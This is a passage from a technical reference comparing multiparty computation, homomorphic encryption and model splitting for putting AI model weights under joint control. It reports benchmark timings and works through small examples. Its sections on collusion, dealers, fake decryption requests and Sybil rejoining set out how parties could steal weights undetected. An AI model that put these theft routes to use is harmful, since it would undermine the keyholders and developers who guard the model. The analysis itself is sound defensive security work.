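| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 5.6 s | 69 GB | 3.9 s |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 8.9 s | 134 GB | 5.1 s |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.2 s | 83 GB | 4.3 s |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 10.6 s | 160 GB | 6.6 s |

LLaMA-7B inference therefore went from minutes to seconds in three years, but sending the keys now takes much longer than the inference itself. Transferring 134 gigabytes of keys over a ten-gigabit link takes nearly two minutes. A language model makes one pass for each token it writes, and every pass uses up fresh keys. Ordinary inference software makes later passes smaller by saving its results for earlier tokens. Without those savings, a 100-token answer to a 64-token prompt would need more than 13 terabytes of keys.

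These times are for two GPUs close together. For a local network (one gigabyte per second and a 0.5-millisecond round trip), Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base, a small language model with 110 million weights, would take 3.4 seconds instead of 1.1. For a wide-area network (400 megabytes per second and a 4-millisecond round trip), they project 9.9 seconds. The two projections imply about 1,100 round trips for one pass through BERT-base's 12 layers. Ma and colleagues give no such projections for GPT-Neo or LLaMA. By the same formula, computation and data transfer for GPT-Neo would take about 12 seconds on the local network and 24 on the wide-area one, not counting round-trip delays.

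### Whose secret is it?

FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default. It hides the user's prompt from two servers that both know the model. This is useful for medical records but gives no joint control, because either server could run the model alone. Ma and colleagues write that their method also works when the weights are in shares. Their running times are best read as a lower bound for joint control with this approach, because multiplying two hidden numbers takes more work than multiplying a hidden number by a public one.

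| System | Who does the computing | Who knows the weights | Largest model above | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | Nobody | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 200 s |
| Sigma | Two parties and a dealer | The provider | Llama2-13B | 38 s |
| FuseFSS | Two servers and a dealer | Everybody, by default | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 10.6 s |

The fastest recent results rely heavily on the weights being public. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a winning privacy-competition entry that predicts whether a secret drug molecule will bind to a known protein. The entry takes under 10 milliseconds per prediction and comes within 0.02% of the plaintext model's results. Its designers moved most of the model's capacity to the public protein and kept every operation on the secret drug linear in the public weights. This design isn't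 possible when the weights are secret, because every layer uses them. Making the prompt public would hardly help, since after the first multiplication by a hidden weight, every intermediate number is hidden too.

Joint control requires that no server know the model's weights. PUMA has demonstrated this with a large model, taking a few minutes per token, but FuseFSS and Sigma have not. *From Models to Services* also mentions BumbleBee, a two-party system with results for LLaMA-7B, and notes that most evaluations of cryptographic inference go no further than BERT-sized models.

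### Two can steal what three must run

All three parties must take part to run a model with PUMA, although its label, "2-out-of-3", suggests that any two would be enough, as they are for recovering a key with Shamir's scheme. In the multiplication above, parties 1 and 2 can compute seven of the nine products between them. The other two, 12×7 and 27×8, each need one share that party 1 lacks and another that party 2 lacks. Only party 3 has both.

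But parties 1 and 2 together have 12, 30 and 27, which they can add to get the weight. They can do this for every weight and then run the model on an ordinary GPU without the third party. Running the model properly takes all three parties, so any one of them can stop it, but this requirement doesn't prevent two from colluding to steal the weights.

A dealer creates the same problem because it knows every mask. In the eight-position example, a server that sees the public total of 3 and learns from the dealer that the mask was 6 can work out that the hidden number is 5. Either server can unmask the weights in the same way, and so steal the model with the dealer's help. The two servers can also steal it together by pooling their shares.

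| Arrangement | Needed to run the model | Can stop it alone | Enough to rebuild the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | All three | Any one | Any two |
| Two servers with shared weights and a dealer | Both servers, with keys from the dealer | Either server, or the dealer | Any two of the three |
| Additive sharing among n parties, without a dealer | All n | Any one | All n |
| Shamir sharing, 5-of-9, without triples | All nine | Any one | Any five |
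| Shamir sharing, 6-of-9, with triples from a dealer | Any six, with triples from the dealer | The dealer (or any four parties together) | Any six, or the dealer and one party |

The last two rows matter for the 6-of-9 rule that MacAskill's nine founding states might choose. In Shamir's scheme, six shares determine a polynomial of degree five. If each party multiplies its share of the weight by its share of the input, the results lie on a polynomial of degree ten. Recovering the answer would then take eleven parties, and the group has only nine. Even with a threshold of five, the product has degree eight and all nine parties must take part. With triples, the parties only have to reveal two masked numbers for each multiplication, and any six of them can do that. So a 6-of-9 rule for running the model is possible only if somebody makes the triples.

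The nine states could make the triples themselves. Gupta and colleagues list general and specialised two-party protocols as alternatives to a trusted dealer, and protocols for larger groups also exist. Making triples takes little work for a dealer, but without one it becomes another joint computation and takes much more. Ma and colleagues ran a BERT model with 128 tokens on two systems that use two-party protocols without a dealer. Each took roughly five minutes, against 1.1 seconds for FuseFSS with BERT-base. The comparison is very unfair because the two systems ran on CPUs and FuseFSS ran on GPUs, and Ma and colleagues don't claim it is fair.

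One advantage of MPC over enclaves, which keyholders might value highly, is that each party has to do fresh work for every token. A party can therefore count the tokens and stop whenever it likes, and the operator of a distant data centre can't go on without it. A dealer can also ration use by making only enough keys for an agreed number of passes. This is close to consent for each query, except that the parties see a query's length but not its content. Ma and colleagues warn that private inference can make abuse harder to monitor. They suggest controlling access, limiting how often people can use the model, and auditing outputs when the system reveals them.

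### Parties that break the rules

PUMA, Sigma and FuseFSS all assume that the parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn something from what they see. The security proofs cover one party doing this, but not what someone can learn from the model's answers. The assumption is odd for a project that requires several parties to decrypt the weights because one of them might defect.

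A party that deviates from the protocol can learn about hidden values as well as corrupt the output. Suppose it can see the model's output and adds a huge negative number to one hidden value just before an activation function, which then gives zero. If the model's output doesn't change, the value was probably zero or unimportant anyway. If it does change, the party has learned a little about the hidden value. Repeating this over many queries could reveal more than the semi-honest proof allows.

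Protocols with malicious security stay private even when a party deviates, and they detect the deviation. A common method gives each hidden number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that the parties hold only in shares. Working modulo 17, suppose the number is 7 and the key is 6, so the tag is 42, which reduces to 8. If a cheating party adds 1 to its share of the number, the number becomes 8 and its tag should be 48, which reduces to 14. To escape detection, the party would have to add exactly 6 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know the key. It could guess correctly one time in 17 with numbers this small, but has almost no chance with the sizes used in practice.

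With tags, the parties have to store and compute about twice as much, and the dealer has to make larger keys. The parties also have to run checks before anyone sees an answer. Ma and colleagues leave malicious security to future work and name SHARK (2025) as the system that provides it for function secret sharing. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses trusted hardware to speed it up. That may be worthwhile, but a group that chose MPC to avoid trusting a chip maker should check what the hardware is trusted to do.

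For joint control, malicious security seems worth the overhead. Without it, the keyholders have to trust each other's software and staff on every query, and an honest keyholder who gets a strange answer can't tell whether someone tampered with it.

### More parties

Adding parties makes theft harder under additive sharing because all of them have to collude. Seo and colleagues used CrypTen to measure the overhead of adding parties. They ran two small image-recognition networks on a single laptop, so there were no network delays.

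| Parties | First network (0.8 million weights) | Second network (1.1 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Under 0.1 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 2 | 72 ms | 466 ms |
| 3 | 108 ms | 1,232 ms |
| 4 | 158 ms | 1,811 ms |
| 5 | 268 ms | 3,272 ms |

Going from two parties to five made the first network almost four times slower and the second seven times slower. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the protocol and say the laptop had enough capacity to run all the parties in parallel. But it had eight processor cores, so some of the slowdown may come from the five parties competing for them. Separate machines would remove any competition, but the parties would then have to communicate over a network, and the delay would grow with the distance between them.

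Seo and colleagues state that their system stays confidential even if all parties but one collude. That guarantee depends on where the triples come from. Dong and colleagues describe CrypTen as relying on a third party that supplies the random material and doesn't collude with anyone. If a project keeps that supplier, an insider there and an insider at any one of the parties can together recover the weights, even if there are 50 parties.

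Function secret sharing is most efficient with two parties and loses some of its advantage with more. A group of nine states might therefore have two or three servers do the computing for all of them. If each of three blocs ran one of PUMA's three servers, the system would run at PUMA's speed, but any two blocs could combine their shares to recover the weights. Within each bloc, a single administrator with access to the server might be able to copy the bloc's shares. To guard against this, the states could run each server inside an enclave, so that a bloc would have to break the enclave on its own hardware to get its shares.

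### Collusion leaves no trace

Two colluding parties can easily steal a model from PUMA. Party 1 already has the first two shares of each weight, so it only needs party 2 to send it the third. For LLaMA-7B, the third shares take up 56 gigabytes, which fit on a memory stick. Sending them over the network would also be easy to hide, because the servers normally exchange 1.8 gigabytes per token. The transfer is about as much traffic as 30 tokens.

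Party 3 cannot detect that the other two parties have pooled their shares, because its own shares and the messages it receives stay the same. Malicious security doesn't help, because its checks only catch incorrect messages sent during the computation, and the colluding parties follow the protocol. They can keep answering queries with party 3 while running their own copy of the model elsewhere. Party 3 would find out only if that copy became public or one of them disclosed the collusion.

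Breaking into an enclave leaves some physical evidence that inspectors can look for, such as an opened server. By contrast, a party to an MPC scheme legitimately holds its shares on machines it controls and copies them as part of normal backup. Refreshing the shares regularly stops a thief who needs months to collect them, but two willing parties can pool their current shares.

The scheme's safety depends on choosing parties who won't collude. When any two of three parties can steal the weights together, at most one can be willing to do so. The parties also need to be separate in practice. Dong and colleagues rented all three of their servers from one cloud provider, which is fine for a speed test, but that provider could read all three sets of shares. A real deployment would need different hosts, different administrators and preferably different legal jurisdictions, so that no single government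 could order two parties to hand over their shares. The safest choice of parties is therefore likely to put the servers far apart. MPC is slowest in that arrangement because even a small model needs over a thousand round trips.

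## Computing on weights that stay encrypted under a joint key

MPC requires several servers to exchange messages during every pass of the model. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), one operator does all the computing on weights that the developer has encrypted once under the keyholders' joint public key. The operator gets an encrypted answer, which six of the nine keyholders decrypt together. If the keyholders stop helping, the operator can keep computing but can't read the results.

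### A hidden multiplication

Here is a small version on a clock with 1,000 positions, with 238 as the private key. To encrypt a weight of 2, the developer multiplies it by 100 and picks a random number, 417, and a small random error, 2. It stores the 417 together with 417×238 + 200 + 2, which is 448 on this clock. Anyone with the key can subtract 417×238 (246 on the clock) from 448, get 202, and round to the nearest hundred to find the weight. (With the joint public key, the developer can encrypt without knowing the 238. The formula is a little longer.)

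To multiply the hidden weight by an input of 3, the operator triples both stored numbers modulo 1000 and gets 251 and 344. Someone with the key would multiply 251 by 238 to get 738 modulo 1000, then subtract that from 344 to get 606, which rounds to 600 and represents 6.

The error, usually called noise, protects the key. Without it, anyone who guessed that the weight was 2 could subtract 200 from the stored number and divide by 417 to get the key. With noise, each equation linking a stored number to the key is only approximately true, and at the sizes used in practice nobody knows a feasible way to solve them. But the noise grows with every step of the computation. Here it went from 2 to 6, and once it passes 50, the answer rounds to the wrong hundred.

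Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than adding them. Suppose 2 and 3 are scaled up by 100 and, with noise, become 202 and 301. Their product is 60,802, and dividing by 100 gives about 608, which represents 6 with noise of 8. The modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, has to be larger than 60,802, and the division shrinks it by a factor of 100. Multiplying the ciphertexts also produces a term containing the square of the private key. The operator removes this term with an evaluation key, which the keyholders make jointly and which doesn't let anyone decrypt. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the evaluation keys for machine-learning work at 10 to 50 gigabytes.

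### Bootstrapping and packing

After enough multiplications, the clock (the ciphertext's modulus) is too short for another one. The operator then bootstraps the ciphertext by running the decryption formula on it while everything, including a copy of the private key, stays encrypted. This produces the same hidden number on a long clock. Bootstrapping itself consists largely of multiplications. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses settings under which bootstrapping takes 15 successive multiplications and leaves room for 13 more before the next bootstrapping.

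The keyholders can instead refresh the ciphertext together. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning a model across several organisations, includes a "collective refresh" in which every party contributes a share to restore the ciphertext's capacity for further computation. This saves the operator a lot of work, but the parties must exchange messages constantly, as in MPC.

The systems below all use CKKS, an encryption scheme that treats the noise as rounding error in approximate arithmetic. At common settings, one CKKS ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once. The operator can also rotate the numbers through the slots. Packing means deciding which number goes in which slot.

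The matrix from the beginning of this reference has rows (3, −1) and (1, −3), and the input is (2, 1). The operator multiplies the input slot by slot by the matrix's diagonal, (3, −3), and gets (6, −3). It then rotates the input to (1, 2), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (−1, 1), and gets (−1, 2). The two results add up to (5, −1), which is the product of the matrix and the input.

Rotations are slow, so packing greatly affects the running time. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Yu and colleagues needed 52 rotations instead of 252, and in one CPU test the time fell from 26 seconds to 1.3. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that a full run took 366 seconds with their own packing, Themis, and 1,652 seconds with one adapted from an earlier system.

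CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so the model's other functions have to be replaced with polynomials that are accurate only over a limited range. Outside that range a polynomial can be very wrong, and the operator can't see when this happens. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample text and widened them by a factor of 1.2. For joint control, the developer would have to do this before deleting the plaintext weights.

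### One joint key or a key for each party

In threshold FHE, the keyholders each hold a share of one private key. *Tulva* (2026) defines threshold FHE much like the threshold decryption of a stored key, with each keyholder contributing a partial decryption.

In multi-key FHE, each party makes its own key pair without a joint ceremony and encrypts its own data. The operator can compute on data encrypted under different keys, but decrypting the result requires every key involved, and in most schemes the ciphertexts grow with the number of keys. Multi-key FHE suits hospitals that each bring their own patient records. A joint key is a better fit for the weights of a finished model, because they are a single secret that the developer encrypts once. It also allows a rule such as letting any 6 of 9 parties decrypt.

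Threshold CKKS already works for small calculations. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), sites built a public key in a chain, each adding its contribution and keeping its own share. They then fitted a survival model for lymphoma patients, and every coefficient matched the unencrypted result to within two trillionths. However, every site had to take part in each decryption. The *HE-OFT* implementation also sets the threshold to the full number of parties, although its security argument covers lower thresholds.

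### Why the keyholders add noise

Joint decryption could leak the key if the keyholders did it naively. Suppose three of them hold 401, 322 and 515, which add up to 1,238, or 238 on the clock. To decrypt the answer (251, 344), each multiplies 251 by its share, which gives 651, 822 and 265 on the clock. These add up to 1,738, or 738 on the clock, and 344 − 738 is 606, as before.

But the 251 is public, so anyone who sees the first keyholder's 651 can divide by 251 and get its share, 401. The raw result of a single answer would also expose the whole private key. That result is 6 away from 600, and the operator tripled the original noise, so it knows that noise was 2. Removing the noise from the stored weight leaves the exact equation 417 × key = 246, so the key is 238.

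Each keyholder therefore adds its own random error before sending anything. With errors of 19, −31 and 27, they send 670, 791 and 292, and the result is 591. This still rounds to 6, but its distance from 600 no longer reveals the original noise. Dividing 670 by 251 now gives 170, which isn't the share.

In practice, the added noise has to be many orders of magnitude larger than the noise from the computation, or someone could average it out over many answers. The ciphertext modulus must therefore still be fairly large at decryption. CKKS doesn't round its noise away, so the added noise also reduces precision somewhat.

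A t-of-n rule complicates this, because the multipliers that combine Shamir shares would also magnify the added noise. The keyholders can avoid that by first agreeing on which six will take part, then applying the multipliers to their shares and adding the noise last. If one of the six then drops out, the others have to start again with a replacement.

### What the published systems encrypt

Most research on FHE for language models aims to keep users' prompts private, not to put the weights under joint control. The user sends an encrypted prompt to the company that runs the model. The company never sees the unencrypted prompt, but it can read its own weights.

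None of the five systems in the table below encrypts the model's weights or uses a joint key. Jayashankar et al. and Yu et al. both write that the server holds the model in plaintext. Fan et al. treat the weights as public information, and their users look up the model's first table of weights on their own computers. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) feeds the weights in as readable constants. AEGIS, the system in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao et al., 2026), prepares plaintext weights in advance and encrypts only the user's input.

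| System | Hardware | Model and task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | One H100 | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 366 s |
| TurboFHE | One H100 | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Eight H100s | Same | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | Same | 21.6 s |
| Cerium | Several GPUs | Llama-3-8B, time to first token | 43 s |
| Cachemir | One A100 | Llama-3-8B, each output token | About 97 s |
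| AEGIS | Four A100s | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 193 s |
| AEGIS | Four A100s | BERT-Base, 2,048 tokens | 5,036 s |

Most of these figures cover only processing the prompt. Cachemir's 97 seconds is the time to generate one token, with a 64-token prompt and 512 tokens in total. Like ordinary software, Cachemir saves its results for earlier tokens. At that rate, a 100-token answer takes 2 hours and 41 minutes. Yu and colleagues calculated the 97 seconds by timing the parts of one layer and adding them up. Bootstrapping accounts for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer.

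An ordinary pass through Llama-3-8B reads about 16 gigabytes of weights, which takes an A100 about 8 milliseconds at its memory bandwidth of two terabytes per second. Cachemir takes about 12,000 times as long.

Progress has been fast. THOR, the earlier system that Fan and colleagues adapted, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, and You and colleagues now do it in 24.6 seconds. Long inputs remain hard. AEGIS took 26 times as long to process 16 times as many tokens. TurboFHE was only 3.7 times faster on eight H100s than on one, partly because bootstraps often can't start until others finish.

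There is less evidence on answer quality. Fan and colleagues found that replacing Llama-3-8B's functions with polynomials raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. Their draft has only a placeholder for the fully encrypted run's perplexity, although in a separate test three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token. In a test by You and colleagues, the model's final internal numbers had a relative error of 0.035% after decryption.

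### What encrypted weights would add

These times are lower bounds for joint control, because encrypting the weights too turns every product of a weight and an intermediate number into a product of two ciphertexts. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) treats multiplying two encrypted matrices as a separate problem from multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one.

Fan and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of the difference. Attention already multiplies encrypted matrices by each other, because both come from the prompt. In the model's first layer, this took 0.80 seconds for about 134 million individual multiplications, a count inferred from the model's dimensions. The products with readable weights took 5.32 seconds for about 28 billion, so multiplying two encrypted matrices was about 30 times slower per multiplication. If every weight product were slowed that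 much, the 366-second run would take about an hour and a half. This estimate is crude because the packing for attention wasn't designed for weight matrices, and a better algorithm could well close much of the gap.

Encrypted weights would also need more memory. Gong and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit weight grows about 110 times when the server prepares it for use with ciphertexts. A ciphertext has two parts of that size, so at the same settings an encrypted weight would grow about 220 times. Llama-3-8B would then take up 3.5 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

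The real figure could be larger, because common packings repeat each weight many times to save on rotations. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that this brings the weights of Llama-3-8B to 112 terabytes. They compress that more than 100-fold by storing each repeated value once, but this doesn't work on encrypted weights because encryption destroys the repetition. The operator could instead store each encrypted weight once and make the copies with rotations, but that would take more computing.

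Encrypting the weights would rule out other shortcuts too. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the server adds, subtracts or skips each encrypted number instead of multiplying. This made matrix products 5.8 to 8 times faster than in an earlier system. A server that can't read the weights doesn't know which of the three operations to do.

### One operator instead of several

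FHE's main advantage over MPC is that it needs little communication. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, so the scores for the next one fill four ciphertexts, each of which can be as small as one megabyte at the end of the computation. Sending all four to each of six keyholders and getting the partial decryptions back would take tens of megabytes in a single round trip, or somewhat more with the larger modulus needed for the added noise. PUMA, which uses MPC, moved 1.8 gigabytes for its first token. With FHE, the keyholders could be on different continents and use ordinary computers.

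Encrypting the weights under a joint key also sets the same threshold for approving an answer and for stealing the weights. Under a 6-of-9 rule, both take six keyholders, whereas PUMA needs three parties to run the model but only two to steal it. No dealer knows the masks, and the operator learns nothing about the weights even if five keyholders help it.

Jayashankar and colleagues write that FHE's confidentiality doesn't depend on trusting hardware or on parties not colluding. This holds when a user keeps their own key, but when nine parties share the key, confidentiality depends on six of them not colluding.

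FHE's disadvantage is that it needs more computing than MPC, though the gap is no longer enormous when the weights are readable. On the same type of GPU, with Llama models of 8 billion weights, FuseFSS (MPC) took 10.6 seconds on two cards for a 64-token prompt, and TurboFHE took 85 seconds on one card for 128 tokens. Hiding the weights should widen the gap considerably. In MPC, multiplying two hidden matrices takes each party only a few ordinary matrix products, while in FHE the increase in computing may be closer to the factor of 30 above. MPC looks like the better choice for parties that can put their servers close together and trust one another not to collude in pairs. FHE is better for parties that are far apart or too many to run servers jointly, provided they need few answers and can wait for them.

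### What the keyholders are decrypting

As with MPC, the keyholders have to act for every token and can stop the model at any point. They can also insist on reading the prompt first, because the weights stay protected even if the prompt is visible.

Keyholders can't easily tell what they are decrypting, because an encrypted weight looks just like an encrypted answer. A dishonest operator could send them ciphertexts from the weights file, after adding an encrypted zero to each so that it doesn't match the stored copy. Llama-3-8B's weights fill about 244,000 ciphertexts. At four ciphertexts per token, the keyholders would decrypt the whole model in about 61,000 tokens, and the operator wouldn't have to run the model for the fake requests.

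The simplest precaution is for the keyholders to combine the partial decryptions themselves and send the operator only the chosen token, which carries at most 17 bits, but the keyholders then see every answer. *HE-OFT* describes a key switch that avoids this by turning a result under the joint key into one that only a chosen party can decrypt. The user would then get the answer privately, but a user working with the operator could receive 32,768 weights at a time.

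To allow private answers, the keyholders could require a second operator to repeat the computation. The arithmetic uses no new randomness, so two honest operators running the same program on the same ciphertexts should get identical results, and the keyholders would decrypt only if the results match. This doubles the computing, but both operators would have to collude to get a false request through.

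None of these checks stops six keyholders from colluding to steal the weights. They can decrypt the weights file instead of an answer, or pool their shares. Theft is more tempting because a decrypted copy would run thousands of times faster than one under FHE.

Six colluding states need the encrypted weights as well as their key shares. If only the operator has the weights, the states must also get its help or break into its systems. Giving each of the nine states a copy, as seemed sensible for a stored model, would let six of them decrypt the weights on their own.

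## Giving each party a different part of the network

In model splitting, each party runs its own layers unencrypted, at ordinary speed. The only protection is that the missing layers are hard to rebuild, and researchers have to measure how hard.

Martic and colleagues describe a network split between two parties, Alice, who holds the first layer, and Bob, who holds the rest. Alice runs her layer on an input and sends the resulting activations to Bob, who finishes the computation. To train the model, Bob also calculates how the error would change with each activation and sends that back so that Alice can adjust her weights. Neither can complete a step alone. If the parties split the model from the first training step, there is never a whole copy that they need to delete.

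The parties send each other little data. Llama-3-8B passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for each token, or 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, which is a tiny fraction of what MPC needs. The distance between parties matters more. If nine states each held a part and every hop between them took 50 milliseconds, each token would need nine hops (eight between parts and one back to the start), or 0.45 seconds, and a 100-token answer would take 45 seconds. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites Petals, a system that spreads a model over many people's computers, as reaching 6 tokens per second on a model with 70 billion weights.

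### Measuring the cost of a missing part

Martic and colleagues give their attacker everything except the missing weights: the other layers, the program, and the full training data. They call the attacker's task model completion and define its hardness as

$$\text{hardness}(\alpha) = \inf_{T'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C'_{T'}(\ell_\alpha)}{C_T(\ell_\alpha)}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of steps the original training took to bring the error down to a level $\ell_\alpha$. The numerator is the number of steps a retraining method $T'$ takes to reach the same level, and taking the infimum means using the fastest method available. The level is set by $\alpha$, the fraction of the original progress the attacker wants to recover. Suppose an untrained image classifier gets every answer wrong and the finished one gets 40% wrong. Then $\alpha = 0.8$ means an error rate of 52%. If training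 took 20,000 steps to reach 52% and the attacker takes 4,000, the hardness at 0.8 is 0.2. The hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always train from scratch.

Nobody can try every retraining method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on how hard retraining is. Someone may later find a faster method.

### Experiments on small networks

In 2018 the group trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet photo collection, and three game-playing agents: A3C and Rainbow on Atari games, and IMPALA on 28 levels of a simulated 3D world. They then replaced the weights in one layer (or one block of layers) with random numbers and retrained, repeating each experiment three to ten times.

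The table shows how much retraining was needed, as a share of the original training, with the better of the two main retraining methods. The ranges cover the different layers removed.

| Model | Full recovery | 80% of the progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, saved experience available | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| Rainbow, saved experience erased | 70–71% | 59–66% |
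| IMPALA | 39–51% | 33–55% (for 90%) |

The best method was usually to fill the gap with random weights and retrain the whole network. Freezing the surviving layers and training only the gap mostly did worse, though it did better on some A3C layers and for partial recovery of ResNet50. On A3C, filling the gap with a bigger layer also did worse, and using different kinds of random starting weights made no clear difference.

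The number of missing weights had surprisingly little effect on the compute needed to replace them. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and one of its later layers has 16.8 million, yet replacing either took about 40% of the compute needed to train the whole network from scratch. In A3C, replacing the first layer, which has 0.6% of the weights, took 66%, while replacing a later layer with 93% of the weights took 33%.

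The 40% figure may overstate how much training an attacker needs. For AlexNet, recovering 90% of the progress took exactly half the original training for every layer, with no variation between runs. This appears to be an effect of the learning-rate schedule. The original run cut its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a tenth after 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining run did so after 30,000. A network's error often drops sharply at such a cut. If the 40% for full recovery has the same cause, an attacker with a better schedule could need less training.

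Two of the findings are relevant to language models. First, partial recovery took much less training for ResNet50 than for AlexNet. ResNet50, like language models, has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Second, the game-playing agents were often harder to complete than the classifiers, because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and so stops generating useful experience to learn from. Rainbow keeps its last million moves in a buffer, and access to that buffer reduced the training an attacker needed from about 70% to between 39% and 52%. Developers now also train language models partly by trial and error, and a keyholder that has logged a joint model's answers has something quite similar to that buffer.

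### Tests on language models

The closest tests on language models measure slightly different things. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes publishing a model with some of its weights disguised by a Taylor expansion (a way of approximating a function by a sum of simpler terms). As a test, it replaced the protected weights of Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained them to imitate the original model's outputs. The resulting model had a perplexity of 257, against 12.7 for the original. However, *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) found ways to recover weights from the same scheme. When defenders fail to break their own scheme, the result mostly shows how hard they tried. This attempt was probably short, because training a small model from scratch gives a far better perplexity than 257.

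*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces a model's modules with substitutes trained to imitate them. Undoing this for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, took about 50 times as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps. The paper calls this a lower bound because the recovery run had not fully converged, but the bound applies only to that recovery method. Recovery also worked better when the attacker had text similar to what the developer had used, which a partner in joint training would have but an outsider usually wouldn't.

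Partial recovery is less alarming for a language model than the table suggests. A model that guesses evenly among Llama's 128,256 tokens has a perplexity of 128,256. If the finished model has a perplexity of 17, then recovering 90% of the progress, measured in the log-perplexity that training minimises, gives a perplexity of about 41, and recovering 80% gives about 100. Both are poor models. A thief who wants the capabilities that made the model worth guarding needs to recover nearly all of the progress, and the last part is the hardest to recover.

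### Parts that stop fitting together

Long and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, want many strangers to train a model together over the internet and share the income from it. This arrangement fails if one participant can obtain the whole model. Each participant holds only one part, but an attacker could leave, rejoin under a new name, receive another part, and repeat this until they have every part. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack.

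Their remedy is to keep changing the weights in a way that cancels out. Let V be the last table of weights in one part and U the first table in the next. For any invertible matrix T,

$$VU = (VT)(T^{-1}U)$$

so one party can fold T into its table and its neighbour can fold in the inverse, and the model's answers stay the same. Then both delete T.

In the miniature model at the beginning of this reference, the first layer produced (5, 0). Suppose the next party multiplies that by a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (4, −1), which gives (5, 20). If T is a quarter turn, which changes (a, b) into (−b, a), the first party sends (0, 5) instead and the second party's rows become (−2, 1) and (1, 4). The result is still (5, 20). But an attacker who combines the first party's old part with the second party's new one gets the wrong result, (−10, 5).

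The parties repeat this every 30 seconds, applying a fresh random T on top of all the earlier ones. To join a part from Monday to a part from Tuesday, an attacker needs the product of every T in between. Participants see the T's created while they are present, so they can still align parts from neighbouring moments. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they get a part. Skip connections help the defender because the numbers that bypass a layer also need transforming, with a matrix that depends on both ends of the part, which ties the whole part to one moment.

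Long and colleagues use random rotations because these preserve lengths and so keep rounding errors small. After 10,000 rotations, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B had changed by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit formats the models eventually became unusable, unless each party kept a high-precision copy on disk and rotated that. (At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes take about three and a half days.)

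For Llama-3.2-1B on an A100 GPU, the reported overhead is 3% more time, 0.1% more traffic and 10% more GPU memory. One change takes about 0.05 seconds, which is under 0.2% of 30 seconds, so the 3% presumably counts a change for each of the model's 16 layers. The method also works during training. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained with rotations reached validation losses within 0.01 of those from ordinary training, and training took 1.6% longer. All of these results come from a simulation on a single machine, and a real network would add delays.

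The parts of a stitched model are all genuine but don't match. Long and colleagues tested how much such a collection would help an attacker by giving every layer of Llama-3.2-1B a rotation from a different moment and then training the result. It started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Reaching 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to get there from scratch, and reaching 17 took roughly 80%. Like the 2018 figures, these are upper bounds on the computing an attacker would need, and they come from one kind of attack on a small model.

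An attacker could also work out the rotations without retraining, by comparing the numbers that cross a boundary when the same prompt passes at two different times. These differ only by the rotations applied in between. For example, if (5, 0) becomes (0, 5) and (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1), the total rotation is a quarter turn. Llama-3.2-1B passes on lists of 2,048 numbers, so about 2,048 tokens would be enough. Long and colleagues consider repeated inputs very unlikely, because the system sends each input to a random copy of the model. An attacker could still force a repeat by sending fake numbers from another part of the network, and they suggest detecting this by comparing each part's output with its usual range. But in a service open to the public, the attacker can also be a customer and send the same prompt repeatedly, which the system would need to detect too.

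Lightweight scrambling of weights has generally protected them poorly. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack on such scrambling in models stored on users' own devices. In tests on BERT-Base, the attack succeeded almost completely at every stage.

### An attacker who keeps rejoining

How likely is an attacker to collect a matching set? Let p be the attacker's share of all the computers, R the number of copies of each part that run at once, S the number of parts, and T the number of changes during the attack (not the matrix this time). An attacker who holds a part at one moment can convert it to the moment before or after. It therefore needs all S parts within three consecutive moments. The chance of holding some copy of a given part within three moments is about 3pR, the chance for all S parts is that number to the power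 S, and there are T − 2 windows of three moments. The estimate is

$$(T-2)(3pR)^S$$

With a change every 30 seconds, a year has 1,051,200 moments. For an attacker with 1% of the computers:

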